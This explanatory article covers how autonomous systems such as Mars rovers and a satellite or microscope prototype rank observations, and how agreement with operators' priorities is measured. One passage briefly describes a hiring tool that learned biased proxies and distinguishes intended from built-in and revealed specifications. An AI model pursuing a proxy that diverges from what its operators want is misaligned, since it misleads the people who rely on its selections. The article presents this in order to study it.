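# How autonomous systems are told which sensor observations matter, and how that is checked against what their operators want

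## What a priority weighting is and how it is tested

Autonomous systems such as planetary rovers, satellites and self-driving cars usually collect more sensor data than they can act on, store or transmit, so they have to rank their *observations*. An observation can be an image, a single rock within an image, a radar track or a recording. A *priority weighting* is the set of numbers or rules used to score or rank observations by importance. Engineers write or train the weighting on behalf of the *operators*, the people the system works for, such as mission scientists or the crew of a weapon. The weighting stands in for the operators' own priorities, meaning the observations they would put first if they could examine all the data themselves.

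Operators need a weighting because they can't examine all the data, which also makes the weighting hard to check. Mars rovers that choose which rocks to measure are a simple example. *Distributed Instruments for Planetary Surface Science* (Rossi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) describes how these rovers use software that mission scientists tuned to pick targets right after a drive, before the ground team has looked at the new surroundings.

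### Why something has to go first

The Payload for Ultrahigh Energy Observations (PUEO), a balloon-borne detector that looks for radio pulses from neutrinos, collects data faster than its telemetry link can carry them. The drives on board hold the full record, but *The design and flight of the Payload for Ultrahigh Energy Observations (PUEO)* (2026) notes that the team may never recover them if the payload lands somewhere inaccessible. Small satellites have a similar problem. Their operators can rent more ground stations, but capacity grows only in proportion to what they spend, which defeats the purpose of a cheap satellite, as *Adaptive and Robust Image Processing on CubeSats* (2025) points out. Planetary missions also face signal delays of minutes to hours, so a dust devil will be gone before anyone on Earth can ask for a closer look.

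In a car, the data travel only along a short cable, and the scarce resource is computing time. The processor has a fraction of a second to find a pedestrian. One line of research, including *CSRAP* (2025), treats this as a problem of scheduling which parts of the camera's view to examine first.

Human attention is also limited. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile sent out 800,000 alerts about changes in the sky in one night early in 2026, according to Live Science's *Vera C. Rubin Observatory sends scientists 800,000 alerts in just one night*. Scientists expect an eventual 7 million a night, or about 80 for every second of a 24-hour day.

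A control console that shows every sensor reading slows and confuses its operators, and during an engine failure that delay can destroy the engine. Horvitz and Barry (2013) explain why in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, a paper first presented in 1995. They worked with the NASA flight engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's thrusters. Psychologists had found that people process information mostly in sequence and can consider five to nine items at once, perhaps only two amid distractions, so extra readings can hinder a decision even though, in theory, free information can only improve it.

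### From raw data to a short list

Most ranking systems follow similar steps, though some merge or skip a few. Rossi and colleagues illustrate the steps with a network of seismometers on Mars (nobody has flown one yet). Software first detects candidates by looking for the onset of shaking in a mostly quiet record. It then measures *features*, the properties that determine the score, which in this case is the quake's magnitude. A *filter** may remove some candidates before ranking, such as everything from a broken sensor. The software scores and ranks the rest, and the network acts on the top few by sending those recordings to Earth, largest quake first. It summarizes the quiet hours as a mean and a variance.

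The detection and filtering steps before scoring need as much scrutiny as the score, because later steps can't recover what they miss or discard. A quake that the detector misses never gets a score. Filters can also discard much of the data. The European Space Agency's satellite Φ-Sat-1 carried a neural network that recognised cloud-covered images, and onboard cloud detection has since become one of the most common uses of machine learning on small satellites. *Adaptive and Robust Image Processing on CubeSats* reports that it can reduce the images sent to Earth by up to about 67%. This is useful to someone who maps farmland, but it removes the images that someone who studies clouds needs.

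How much a detection error matters also depends on what the system does with the observations it selects. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) compares four ways for a ship-detecting satellite to report what it found. The most compact sends 65 bits per detection, less than two pixels of the raw image, and gives operators the ships' locations but no images. The second adds a small image around each detected ship. The third sends every tile of the scene that contains a detection, so a missed ship is still sent if it is in the same tile as a detected one. The fourth sends the whole scene with the background heavily compressed, so an analyst can still look for ships the detector missed.

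### Four ways of specifying importance

The plainest method is for someone to choose weights by hand. Take an invented system that measures two features of a rock, brightness and oddness of shape, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is

score = w₁ × brightness + w₂ × oddness.

Rock A has features (0.9, 0.2) and rock B has (0.3, 0.8). With weights (0.7, 0.3), A scores 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69 and B scores 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45, so the system measures A. With weights (0.3, 0.7), A drops to 0.41 and B rises to 0.65, so the system measures B. At equal weights they tie at 0.55. Either ranking could be right, depending on whether the operators care more about brightness or shape, which the data can't determine.

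If the system also has a filter that drops any rock with brightness below 0.4, it will drop B whatever the weights are. An engineer who raises the second weight to 0.99 to find more rocks like B will find none, and may spend a long time adjusting the weights when the filter is the cause.

Instead of assigning weights, engineers can write fixed rules that sort observations into classes, as they did for PUEO. Its software reconstructs the direction a radio pulse came from and measures how concentrated the pulse's power is in time. A pulse from below the horizontal goes into the top class if 30% of its power falls within less than 10% of its duration, and into the second class if that share takes up between 10% and 12.5%. Everything else counts as noise-like, including any pulse from above the horizontal, however sharp. The team tuned these thresholds before the flight, using data taken on the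 ground. Rules like these are easy to read and debate, but they put nearly identical pulses, such as one at 12.4% and one at 12.6%, into different classes, even though the operators' interest in them probably differs very little.

A third approach is to learn the score from human judgments. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe an experiment in which people watched pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After hundreds of these choices, the robot could do a backflip without anyone having written a formula for it. The same method works for observations. If a geologist prefers rock B to rock A in the example above (with weights that add up to 1), the weight on brightness must be below 0.5, and each further comparison narrows the range.

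The score can only be as good as the judgments behind it. Rudner and Toner describe a tool for rating job applicants that Amazon trained on the résumés of people it had already hired. The tool learned to favour applicants who resembled past hires, and it marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". A ranking trained on a mission's past selections could likewise reproduce the habits behind them.

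The fourth approach derives importance from the task. The *value of information* is the amount by which an observation is expected to improve a decision. Horvitz and Barry calculate a version of it for readings that the computer already has and the engineer has not yet seen. The computer finds the best action given only the displayed readings, E, and the best action given those plus a hidden reading, e. It then judges both actions by the probabilities that follow from all the available data:

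value of revealing e = U(best action given E and e) − U(best action given E),

where U is the expected utility of an action.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that continuing to fire a failing engine causes a loss of 100, continuing with a healthy one causes no loss, and halting causes a loss of 10 either way. Given the readings already displayed, the chance of failure is 5%, so continuing has an expected loss of 5 and the engineer continues. One more temperature reading would raise the chance to 30%. Continuing would then have an expected loss of 30, which is 20 more than halting, so showing the reading is worth 20. If the reading raised the chance only to 8%, the engineer would continue anyway, and showing it would be worth nothing, however strange it looked. Horvitz and Barry also subtract the loss caused by the time it takes to read the extra number. If that loss is more than 20, it is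 better to leave the reading out.

This is the most principled of the four, but also the most demanding, because it needs a list of possible actions, a utility for every outcome and a good model of the engine. The Shuttle engineers could choose between continuing, halting and redirecting fuel, but a mission looking for something nobody has seen before has no such list. The formula also assumes an ideal decision-maker, so Horvitz and Barry developed a second measure that uses a model of what a real operator, perhaps a trainee, would do with the same screen. They built a prototype that highlighted the most valuable readings in colour. They report that its users were enthusiastic, but give no measurement of whether decisions improved.

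### When to act on an uncertain detection

Detectors are rarely certain, so a system also needs a rule for how much certainty is enough. Two errors are possible. A *miss* is an important observation that the system ranks too low or ignores, and a *false alarm* is an unimportant one that it ranks too high. Let a miss cost M and a false alarm cost F, let correct decisions cost nothing, and let p be the probability that the observation is important. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and ignoring the observation has an expected cost of pM. Acting is cheaper when

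pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M).

This is the standard result of cost-sensitive decision-making, which *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out in general form. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If F = 1 and M = 99, it is 1%, so the system should act even on a detection that is 98% likely to be a false alarm. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. Only the ratio of M to F matters, so operators can say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss, without putting a price on the miss.

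The formula depends on an accurate p. *To do or not to do* (2021) stresses that the threshold needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in a hundred of the detections given 1% should turn out to be real. Many classifiers rank observations correctly but produce scores that are badly wrong as probabilities, which can make a system act at the wrong moment. Elkan criticises the scores of naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type, on these grounds, because their estimates tend to be too close to 0 or 1.

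Limited capacity can also override the threshold. If 400 observations pass the 1% threshold but the link can carry only 50, the actual cut-off is set by the fiftieth-ranked observation. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) therefore builds the resource limit into the threshold.

### Measuring agreement with people

An *agreement test* compares the system's selection or ranking with human judgments on the same observations. In the simplest kind, people see the system's choice beside a random one and say which they prefer. The result is hard to interpret without a *chance baseline*, the agreement that a random or untargeted selection would reach. A score of 60% is only 10 points above chance in a two-way comparison, where the baseline is 50%, but it is 40 points above chance if the system has to find the best rock among five, where the baseline is 20%.

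When people have labelled each observation as important or not, two other measures apply. *Precision* is the share of the system's selections that are important. *Recall* is the share of the important observations that the system selected. Suppose there are 1,000 recordings, 20 of them important, and the system sends 50, of which 15 are important. Precision is 15/50, or 30%, and recall is 15/20, or 75%. A random 50 would contain one important recording on average, for a precision of 2% and a recall of 5%. Low precision wastes bandwidth, and operators will notice it because they receive the useless recordings. Low recall is much harder to notice, because measuring it requires knowing what was in the 950 recordings the system did not send. The usual remedy is a *random audit*, in which people inspect a random sample of what the system ranked low or threw away.

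A third measure, Kendall's rank correlation, compares whole rankings. It takes every pair of items and counts how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order and how many in opposite orders. The difference, divided by the number of pairs, runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, with an average of 0 for random order. Four items make six pairs. If the scientists' order is A, B, C, D and the system's is A, C, B, D, five pairs agree and one disagrees, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Swapping A and B instead would also give 0.67. But if the spacecraft can send only one recording, swapping B and C does no harm, while swapping A and B sends the wrong recording. A rank correlation therefore has to be read together with the number of items the system will act on.

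### Wanted, written and computed

When a test shows disagreement, the fault can lie in the priority as written or in how the software measures it. In the Mars seismometer example, the scientists might want the recordings that reveal most about the planet's interior, but write the priority as "largest magnitude first". Rossi and colleagues call magnitude only "a simple proxy for scientific utility". A small quake in a region where nobody has recorded one could well teach the scientists more than another large one in a familiar place. The software also has to compute magnitude from recorded ground motion, and a gust of wind or a faulty sensor may produce a large value when there was no quake.

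Rudner and Toner call these levels the *ideal specification*, which is what the designers want; the *design specification*, which is the proxy they actually build in; and the *revealed specification*, which is how the system behaves in use. The distinction matters because problems at different levels need different repairs. For example, a system that misses important quakes needs a new rule if the rule selects the wrong ones, but a repaired or better seismometer if the sensor is at fault.

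An agreement test compares what people want with what the software computes, but it doesn't check the steps in between. One way to locate a fault is to apply the written rule by hand to data that has been carefully checked for errors. If the scientists dislike the resulting order, the rule is wrong; otherwise, the fault is in the measurements or the code.

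## Mars rovers that choose which rocks to measure

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), software that lets a Mars rover choose rocks to study without waiting for instructions from Earth. The rover Opportunity first used it in 2010 to pick subjects for a high-resolution camera. Curiosity has used it routinely since May 2016 and Perseverance since May 2022, both to aim a laser that turns a tiny spot of rock into plasma. The plasma's light shows which chemical elements the rock contains.

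The teams on Earth usually send commands once, early in each *sol* (Martian day). If the plan includes a drive, the rover ends up somewhere nobody has seen, often with hours of light and power to spare. The laser is hard to use there because each shot samples a spot only 1 or 2 mm across, and a series covers a few centimetres. Without AEGIS, the team has to leave the laser idle or fire it *blind*, without choosing a target. Scientists can't name targets in terrain they haven't seen, as Smith, Niekum and colleagues point out in *Concepts for Science Autonomy during Robotic Traverse and Survey*, but they can state their priorities in advance.

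### From an image to a laser target

The rover first takes a stereo image with its navigation cameras. A program called Rockster (Rock Segmentation Through Edge Regrouping) then looks for rocks by searching the image for closed outlines. It measures how sharply the brightness changes from pixel to pixel and links the sharpest changes into lines. Many of these lines are useless because they trace the horizon or the texture inside a rock. The outlines of rocks also have gaps where the rock is about as bright as the ground behind it. Rockster therefore cuts the lines into short, nearly straight pieces and bridges the small gaps between them.

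The last step is *background flooding*. *Onboard Autonomous Rover Science* (Castano, Estlin and colleagues, 2007) compares it to water pouring into the picture from its sides. The water can't cross a line, so it covers the open ground and leaves any fully enclosed area dry. Each dry area becomes a candidate. Most are rocks, but a small crater, a wheel track or a patch of soil between stones can also have a closed outline.

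Using stereo vision to find rocks by their height instead would often miss *outcrop*, which is bedrock that shows at the surface. Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues note in *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover* (2012) that outcrop often lies flush with the soil. Rockster also has to use little computation. According to NASA JPL, the rover's processor runs at 133 MHz, and a full run of AEGIS takes between two and a half and seven and a half minutes.

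AEGIS then measures each candidate's brightness, size and shape. Brightness is the average grey value of the pixels inside the outline. Shadows can lower it, so it is only a rough guide to how reflective the rock is. Size can be the area in pixels. For shape, the software fits an ellipse to the outline to measure its elongation, and divides the square of the perimeter by the area to get a ruggedness score. This score is about 12.6 for a circle, 16 for a square, and higher for a jagged outline.

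AEGIS then filters the candidates. Some filters reflect scientific preferences, such as a minimum size, while others protect the measurement or the rover. AEGIS drops candidates outside the laser's range and those whose distance it can't estimate well, because the instrument needs the distance in order to focus. It also drops any that would make the instrument point too near the sun or fire the laser at the rover itself.

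AEGIS ranks the remaining candidates, selects the top one or two, and marks the centre of each so that the mast can point the instrument there. The mast's pointing is typically uncertain by about 2 milliradians, or 1 cm at a distance of 5 m. This error matters little for a large slab of bedrock but is enough to miss a thin mineral vein. AEGIS has a second mode for this problem, in which people on Earth choose the target and the software only corrects the aim, using a close-up image.

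The operators also have to decide how cautious the rock detection should be. Estlin and colleagues usually ran Rockster in a strict mode that produced few false detections but missed more rocks. This makes sense when the rover will measure only one target, because a false detection can waste the measurement, while missing a rock does harm only if no other interesting one is in view.

### The ranking formula

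On Opportunity, scientists described what they wanted in a *target signature*, such as "large and dark". AEGIS turned it into a score:

f = α₁x₁ + βα₂x₂.

Here x₁ and x₂ are the values of two features. Each α is 1 if the scientists prefer high values of that feature and −1 if they prefer low ones. β ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much the second feature counts compared with the first. If the scientists care about only one feature, β is 0.

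Suppose the scientists want large, dark rocks, so α₁ = 1 for size and α₂ = −1 for brightness. In an invented example with both features on a scale from 0 to 1, rock A has size 0.8 and brightness 0.6, and rock B has size 0.6 and brightness 0.1. With β = 0.5, A scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and B scores 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the rover photographs B. With β = 0.25, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.575, so it photographs A. The order changes at β = 0.4. A scientist who enters 0.5 because it looks moderate has therefore chosen B over A without having seen either rock.

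Estlin and colleagues had allowed any number of features in earlier versions, but cut the number to two because the rover's command for AEGIS had too few parameters for more. The formula also can't favor a middle value, such as medium-sized rocks, because its score always rises or always falls as a feature increases. And it compares only the candidates in one image, so if scientists ask for bright targets, the brightest candidate ranks first even if it is dull, regardless of what it is made of.

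AEGIS changed somewhat for the later rovers. On Curiosity, it ranks candidates by how closely their features match the requested signature, according to *Novelty-Driven Onboard Target Selection in Grayscale and Color Mars Rover Images* (Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues, 2021). On Perseverance, the team calls the full set of Rockster settings, filters and ranking parameters a *scene profile*. Scientists can change the profile every time they send commands, but in practice they keep one default for long periods.

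Estlin and colleagues list up to ten top candidates from each of sixteen runs on Opportunity. Of the 117 candidates, 97 were rock and 20 were not. Nineteen of those 20 came from three runs on images that showed mainly soil. AEGIS picked out wheel tracks in one run, cables on the rover's deck in another, and tiny patches, including one near the horizon, in the third, after the team had allowed very small targets. In two other images of mainly soil, it correctly found nothing. The software's reliability therefore depended heavily on the terrain, which an average over all sixteen runs would hide. The counts also don't show whether a geologist would have chosen the same rocks.

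### OASIS and the geologists

AEGIS grew out of a larger JPL project called OASIS (Onboard Autonomous Science Investigation System), which was originally meant to rank images, because a rover on a long drive can take more than it can send to Earth. *Techniques for Onboard Prioritization of Science Data for Transmission* (Castaño, Anderson and colleagues, 2003) describes OASIS's three ranking methods. Each method ranks rocks, and an image takes the rank of its most important rock.

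The first method ranks rocks by their similarity to a signature that scientists request. They can set a target value t for each feature and a weight w for its importance, or they can click on a rock and ask for more like it. The software then computes a weighted distance,

d = √(w₁(x₁ − t₁)² + w₂(x₂ − t₂)² + …),

and puts the rock with the smallest distance first. Unlike the formula on Opportunity, this one can ask for a medium-sized rock, because a rock that is too large loses as much as one that is too small.

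The second method measures *novelty*, which is how much a rock differs from those the rover has already seen. In its simplest version, the software sorts past rocks into clusters with similar features and scores a new rock by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre. The third method looks for representative rocks. It also forms clusters, but it prioritises the rock closest to each centre so that scientists receive an example of every common type. A random selection of images would mostly show the most common type and might leave out the others.

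The same clusters thus produce nearly opposite rankings, depending on whether scientists want the unusual or the typical. If they want both, they have to divide the limited amount of data the rover can transmit between the two. The designers of the microscope system in the next section built this balance into their ranking.

Castaño and colleagues also built a web tool in which planetary geologists could rank sets of images and note their reasons. They planned to use statistical methods for rankings to measure how closely the geologists agreed with one another and how closely the software agreed with them. Software can't match all the experts if the experts disagree, so the agreement among geologists is needed to interpret the software's result. The article shows one expert's ranking of five images but gives no results for the software.

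In August 2002, a test rover took images in the desert near Flagstaff, Arizona, while geologists elsewhere studied what it sent. One image contained a piece of petrified wood, which the remote geologists failed to identify. Scientists who had both visited the site and studied the images considered it one of the most important rocks in the set. One of the project's methods for detecting novelty ranked that image sixth of 25. If the rover had sent only the six top-ranked images, the petrified wood would have been among them, compared with a 24% chance for six images chosen at random.

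The developers chose this single rock as an example after they knew how important it was, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works in general. It is more useful as a warning that agreement tests could penalize good choices. If the remote geologists had ranked the 25 images, they might well have put this one near the bottom, and the software would then have scored worse for choosing it.

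A later trial avoided the problem of expert judgment by having the rover look for rocks that anyone could identify. Castano, Estlin and colleagues report in *OASIS* (2007) that they placed white rocks among the mostly dark ones in JPL's outdoor test area and told the software to look for white. Over ten drives it missed six of 40 and raised no false alarms. Each of the six had appeared in only one or two images. The trial therefore tested detection and left open whether the software could match an expert's priorities.

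### How often AEGIS hits what scientists prefer

AEGIS kept only the ranking by requested signature. The main evidence that it chooses well comes from Curiosity. NASA JPL reports that in the first year of use, more than 93% of its selections were "preferred" targets, compared with about 24% expected from blind targeting. Over roughly the first four years of use (sols 1343 to 2830), the figures were more than 86% and less than 20%.

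Harder terrain, rather than a decline in AEGIS's performance, may explain much of its lower success rate over the longer period, because the blind rate fell too. The gap between the two rates was about 69 percentage points in the first year and more than 66 over the four years.

The meaning of the percentages depends on who decided which targets were preferred, but NASA JPL's summary omits this, along with how the analysts worked out the blind rate. It attributes the figures to papers led by Raymond Francis and Vandi Verma, both members of the AEGIS team, so the results are not an independent evaluation. In a second pair of figures, covering the same four years, more than 90% of AEGIS's targets were outcrop or rock of some kind, compared with less than 40% for blind targeting. "Preferred" therefore seems to mean a narrower group of materials than rock in general, and probably not the best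 target in each image.

That makes the test easier to pass than it sounds. If an image had ten candidates and eight were outcrop, the preferred target, software that picked a candidate at random would succeed 80% of the time, because Rockster had already separated rock from soil. Blind targeting doesn't benefit from that separation, so comparing AEGIS with it measures the value of the whole system, which the mission needs to know when it decides whether to use AEGIS at all. To find out whether the *ranking* adds anything, the analysts would have to compare it with a random choice among the same candidates.

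The test also leaves out the targets AEGIS passed over. If bedrock is a preferred material, a rover that measures an ordinary slab of bedrock beside a meteorite scores a success. In the previous section's terms, the figures resemble precision and do not measure recall. If "preferred" simply means the material specified in the profile, the test checks whether the software follows its instructions, but not whether the instructions match what the scientists want.

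A stricter test would take fairly little work, because the rover already sends Earth the image that AEGIS used, along with the candidate targets and the ranking criteria. Scientists who hadn't seen AEGIS's choice could pick their own target from the same image, and the team could count how often they agreed with AEGIS. The team could also count how often two scientists agreed with each other, which would show how much agreement it could reasonably expect from AEGIS.

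### More measurements are a separate gain

NASA JPL also reports that Curiosity's laser fired an average of 311 shots per sol after AEGIS came into use, up from 255. It describes this as a 25% increase, although the two figures give 22%. The shot count measures how much the rover did and doesn't show whether AEGIS chose the right rocks, because blind shots would also have raised it.

By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance. The Perseverance team relies on it most during long drives, which take up time that people would otherwise have for targeted measurements. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2.44 km drive from Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel that took 83 sols. The team included AEGIS in 45 of the 48 sets of commands it prepared for this period. AEGIS chose 56 of the 112 targets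 that the laser measured with its usual series of shots, and people chose the rest.

The even split doesn't show whether people and AEGIS agree, because they were choosing from different rocks. People selected targets from images that had already reached Earth, for the rover to measure before it drove on, and AEGIS selected targets where the drive ended. The team's willingness to keep using AEGIS is some evidence that it, too, selects targets they want. But to be worth using, it only has to do better than the usual alternatives at the end of a drive, which are a blind measurement or none.

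Some of AEGIS's selections have led to discoveries. On sol 1612, a rock it picked had the highest chlorine concentration that Curiosity's laser instrument had ever measured, and the science team followed it up. Nobody could have told AEGIS to look for chlorine, because it judges rocks only by their appearance before the laser fires. Scientists care about what a rock is made of, but the profile has to describe it by brightness, size and shape.

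### When light soil outranks rock

The Perseverance team's scientists usually want outcrop, because bedrock that is still in place tells them about the site where it formed, while a loose rock may have come from elsewhere. Outcrop in the places Perseverance has explored is usually lighter than the *regolith*, the loose soil around it, so the team's default profile favours light-toned targets. The profile has worked well across several kinds of terrain, but light tone can fail as a substitute for outcrop. Where there is little outcrop, the profile commonly selects a loose rock, which is still useful.

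Francis and colleagues report that AEGIS sometimes selects a patch of light soil between the rocks when there is no outcrop and the loose rocks are few, small, dark or in shadow. This error occurs when Rockster draws a closed outline around some soil and the ranking then places that patch first because it is lighter than any of the rocks. Rockster appears to outline soil more often where the soil has a rough texture, perhaps because there are more edges for the software to join.

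Some invented brightness values show why the same profile works in one place and fails in another. If outcrop has a brightness of 0.8, soil 0.6 and loose rocks 0.3, a profile that prefers light targets selects outcrop wherever there is any. Take the outcrop away and the order of the other two stays the same, but now the soil comes first. Nothing in the software has broken. The profile never asked for rock, only for lightness, and lightness stopped being a sign of rock when the outcrop disappeared. (A later section deals with the general problem of features that usually occur together.)

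The obvious fixes create new problems. A filter that removed everything darker than 0.7 would remove the loose rocks along with the soil, leaving the rover nothing to measure. A profile that preferred dark targets would select the loose rocks here, but it would choose shadows or dark soil elsewhere. In one of Opportunity's early runs, the scientists asked for dark targets, and the software listed a dark patch of soil among nine rocks. A feature that separates rock from soil directly, perhaps based on texture, would be more reliable, but the software would have to compute it on a slow processor.

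The team has understandably tolerated the problem. Francis and colleagues say that soil measurements make up a small minority of cases, though they give no percentage, and that the scientists sometimes measure soil on purpose, so a soil measurement has some value, though less than one of outcrop. But the rate of soil measurements depends on the landscape, so a profile that performs well over outcrop could perform much worse on a long drive across ground with few rocks. To see this, the team would need to count the errors separately for each kind of terrain.

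On another occasion, AEGIS found no usable target. Perseverance had finished a self-steered drive on a slope, with its camera pointing west and tilted up enough to capture the sun. Rockster found very few candidates in the poor light, and a filter removed them all because the software couldn't estimate their distance with enough confidence. The team avoided a repeat by pointing the camera away from the west on later sols of that drive.

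### Looking for what nobody requested

A profile finds more of what scientists already know they want, but it can't favour a type of rock they didn't expect. Several members of the AEGIS team, with colleagues elsewhere, therefore returned to the second OASIS method and tested whether a rover could rank rocks by novelty.

*Evaluation of Machine Learning Methodologies for Novelty-based Target Selection* describes the start of this work. The researchers used 6,630 candidates that Rockster had found in Curiosity's navigation images between sols 1343 and 2578, which AEGIS had ranked at the time. A member of the rover's science operations team marked examples of novel geology that a good method should find, such as layered rocks and small light veins. In three initial scenarios, a method called Local RX prioritized the novel targets most often, followed by DEMUD and AEGIS.

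Three scenarios are too few to settle much. Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues (2020) published a larger test in *Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers*, with 6,005 candidates of at least 100 pixels from the same range of sols. They compared five methods:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises past candidates as a small set of common patterns. It then tries to rebuild each new candidate from those patterns, and the worse the result, the more novel the candidate.
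- DEMUD works in the same way, but adds each selected candidate to its summary so that it won't select a similar one next.
- Isolation Forest splits the candidates again and again at random values of randomly chosen features. An unusual candidate ends up alone after only a few splits.
- RX measures how far a candidate lies from the average of past candidates, taking into account how much each feature normally varies.
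- Local RX compares each pixel with the pixels just around it and averages the differences over the candidate.

The score for RX is

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of the candidate's features, μ is the average of past candidates and Σ describes how the features vary, separately and together. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If past rocks have an average brightness of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a rock with brightness 0.6 scores 1 and a rock with brightness 0.8 scores 9. With several features, the method can also notice unusual combinations, such as a rock that is both large and dark in a place where large rocks are normally light.

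Francis marked as novel the 108 candidates that the science team might have considered "novel or interesting" and that had not appeared in navigation images on earlier sols. For each of the 28 sols with at least one marked candidate, the researchers counted how many of each method's top two candidates Francis had marked. The highest possible score was 54. Methods that needed past data could use only candidates from earlier sols, as they would on a real rover.

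The researchers also tried three ways of describing a candidate to the software: raw pixels, seven brightness statistics, and AEGIS's own measurements of brightness and shape. Some methods couldn't use all three.

| Method | Raw pixels | Brightness statistics | Brightness and shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 27 | 23 | 34 |
| Local RX | 33 | not tested | not tested |
| DEMUD | 32 | 29 | 26 |
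| PCA | 32 | 25 | 31 |
| RX | not tested | 21 | 32 |

AEGIS scored 23 with the choices it had made for its usual purposes, while random selection averaged 14.5. Every novelty method, when using its best description, beat AEGIS by at least nine targets, which is unsurprising because scientists had not asked AEGIS to look for novelty. AEGIS still did much better than chance, presumably because its profile overlaps with the idea of an interesting rock.

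The choice of description made about as much difference as the choice of method. Isolation Forest came first when it used brightness and shape, but with brightness statistics it only equalled AEGIS, and RX with brightness statistics scored below AEGIS. The researchers chose each method's best description on the same 28 sols they used to report its score, so the top results are probably somewhat optimistic. A lead of one or two targets is very weak evidence that one of the best methods is better than another.

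The test also covers only sols with something novel to find. Random selection picked a novel target about a quarter of the time, so novel targets were common in these images. On an ordinary sol with nothing new in view, a novelty ranking will still put some candidate first, and the test doesn't show how often that would waste a measurement.

### New but not wanted

Francis labeled targets that he considered either novel or interesting, so the labels don't separate the two, and no second person checked his choices. Local RX scored 33 without comparing candidates with anything the rover had seen before. It responds to small details that stand out from their surroundings, such as bright veins, which people often marked as novel. A method's score may therefore reflect how well it finds such details as much as how well it finds novelty.

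Wagstaff and colleagues examined candidates that several methods had ranked highly but Francis had not marked. On sol 1685, some methods selected a rock with the same plate-like layers as two rocks he had marked. It was just as novel, but it was farther away and partly covered by sand, so the laser would probably have hit sand. On sol 1400, the top choices included outlines in which Rockster seemed to have merged several rocks into one. Novelty ranking tends to pick up such mistakes from earlier steps because the merged outlines have odd sizes and shapes. Similarly, when Kerner and colleagues ran the methods without the usual mask for the rover's own body, some of the selections were parts of the rover.

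*Domain-Guided Novelty Detection for Autonomous Exploration* describes a method that models novel data in advance and learns what is normal as it goes. This should reduce the number of useless detections, but it brings back part of the original problem, since someone has to say beforehand what kinds of novelty matter.

Wagstaff and colleagues propose using novelty alongside AEGIS. After each drive, the rover could measure one target that matches the profile and one that is novel. If it has time for only one, scientists could set a threshold score above which a novel target replaces the requested one. The best version of Isolation Forest, one of the novelty methods, shared only 15 of its 56 selections with AEGIS. But the threshold would be another number that scientists have to set before they see the terrain, and the researchers had not yet tested whether the methods could run on a rover's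 limited memory and processor.

Novelty ranking also depends on Rockster to outline the rock first. Kerner and colleagues tested the methods on images of two large meteorites, Lebanon and Littleton, that Curiosity photographed around sol 637. None of the methods selected either meteorite in the grey navigation image, at least partly because Rockster had not outlined them. Even a person finds them hard to see in that image. Rockster did outline them in a colour image from another of the rover's cameras, and every method ranked a target on a meteorite first.

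## A microscope system that ranks recordings for transmission to Earth

While AEGIS chooses what a rover measures next, the Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor (OWLS) chooses what to send to Earth after its instruments have made their recordings. JPL built OWLS as a prototype for missions to icy moons such as Jupiter's Europa and Saturn's Enceladus, which have oceans beneath their ice. Its six instruments, three of them microscopes, look for signs of life in water samples. *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (Wronkiewicz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) estimates that such instruments could produce 10,000 times more data than a spacecraft could transmit.

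One of the microscopes produces about 1.26 gigabytes in 20 seconds. The Enceladus Orbilander, a proposed NASA mission, would transmit 34 kilobits per second, so sending those 20 seconds of data would take more than three days of continuous transmission. Lossy compression can shrink data by a factor of 10 to 50 before the damage becomes obvious, and better technology, such as optical links, might make transmission up to 40 times faster. The combined improvement would still be well short of a factor of 10,000.

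Missions usually record only as much data as they can send to Earth. Wronkiewicz and colleagues argue that this is a poor way to look for life, because signs of life may be rare and scientists would need many more recordings to rule out other explanations for a single promising one. OWLS therefore records more than it can send, summarises each recording and ranks the results.

### From a video to a probability

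The system's holographic microscope produces more data after compression than its other microscopes. It films at 15 frames per second as water flows through a small chamber. A program called HELM (Holographic Examination for Lifelike Motility) looks in the recordings for particles that move under their own power. The team chose motility because it evolved independently in many organisms on Earth and doesn't depend on what an organism is made of. The choice also limits which life HELM looks for, since a living cell that only drifts won't count.

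HELM first estimates the video's background and looks for clusters of pixels that differ from it, treating each cluster as a particle. It then joins each particle's positions from frame to frame into a *track* and computes 23 features of the track, such as the particle's speed, how sharply it turns and how far its direction differs from that of the other particles. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses these features to estimate the probability that the particle is swimming. The forest was trained on tracks that people had labelled as motile or not.

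The two most influential features compare a particle with the others in the same recording. This makes sense in flowing water, where drifting particles all move the same way and a swimmer stands out. It also means HELM will probably do worse when only one particle is in view or when many cells swim together.

HELM also prepares a summary for scientists. It contains the tracks, small full-resolution crops of the particles and a *motion history image*, a picture in which the colour of each pixel shows when it changed most. A drifting particle leaves a straight streak in this image, while a swimming one may leave a curve or a zigzag. The most compact version of the summary averages 667 kilobytes, about 1/1,900 of the raw recording, so the Orbilander could send it in under three minutes.

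### What the utility score rewards

HELM gives each recording a *science utility estimate*, or utility for short:

utility = (P₁d₁ + P₂d₂ + P₃d₃ + P₄d₄ + P₅d₅) / 5n.

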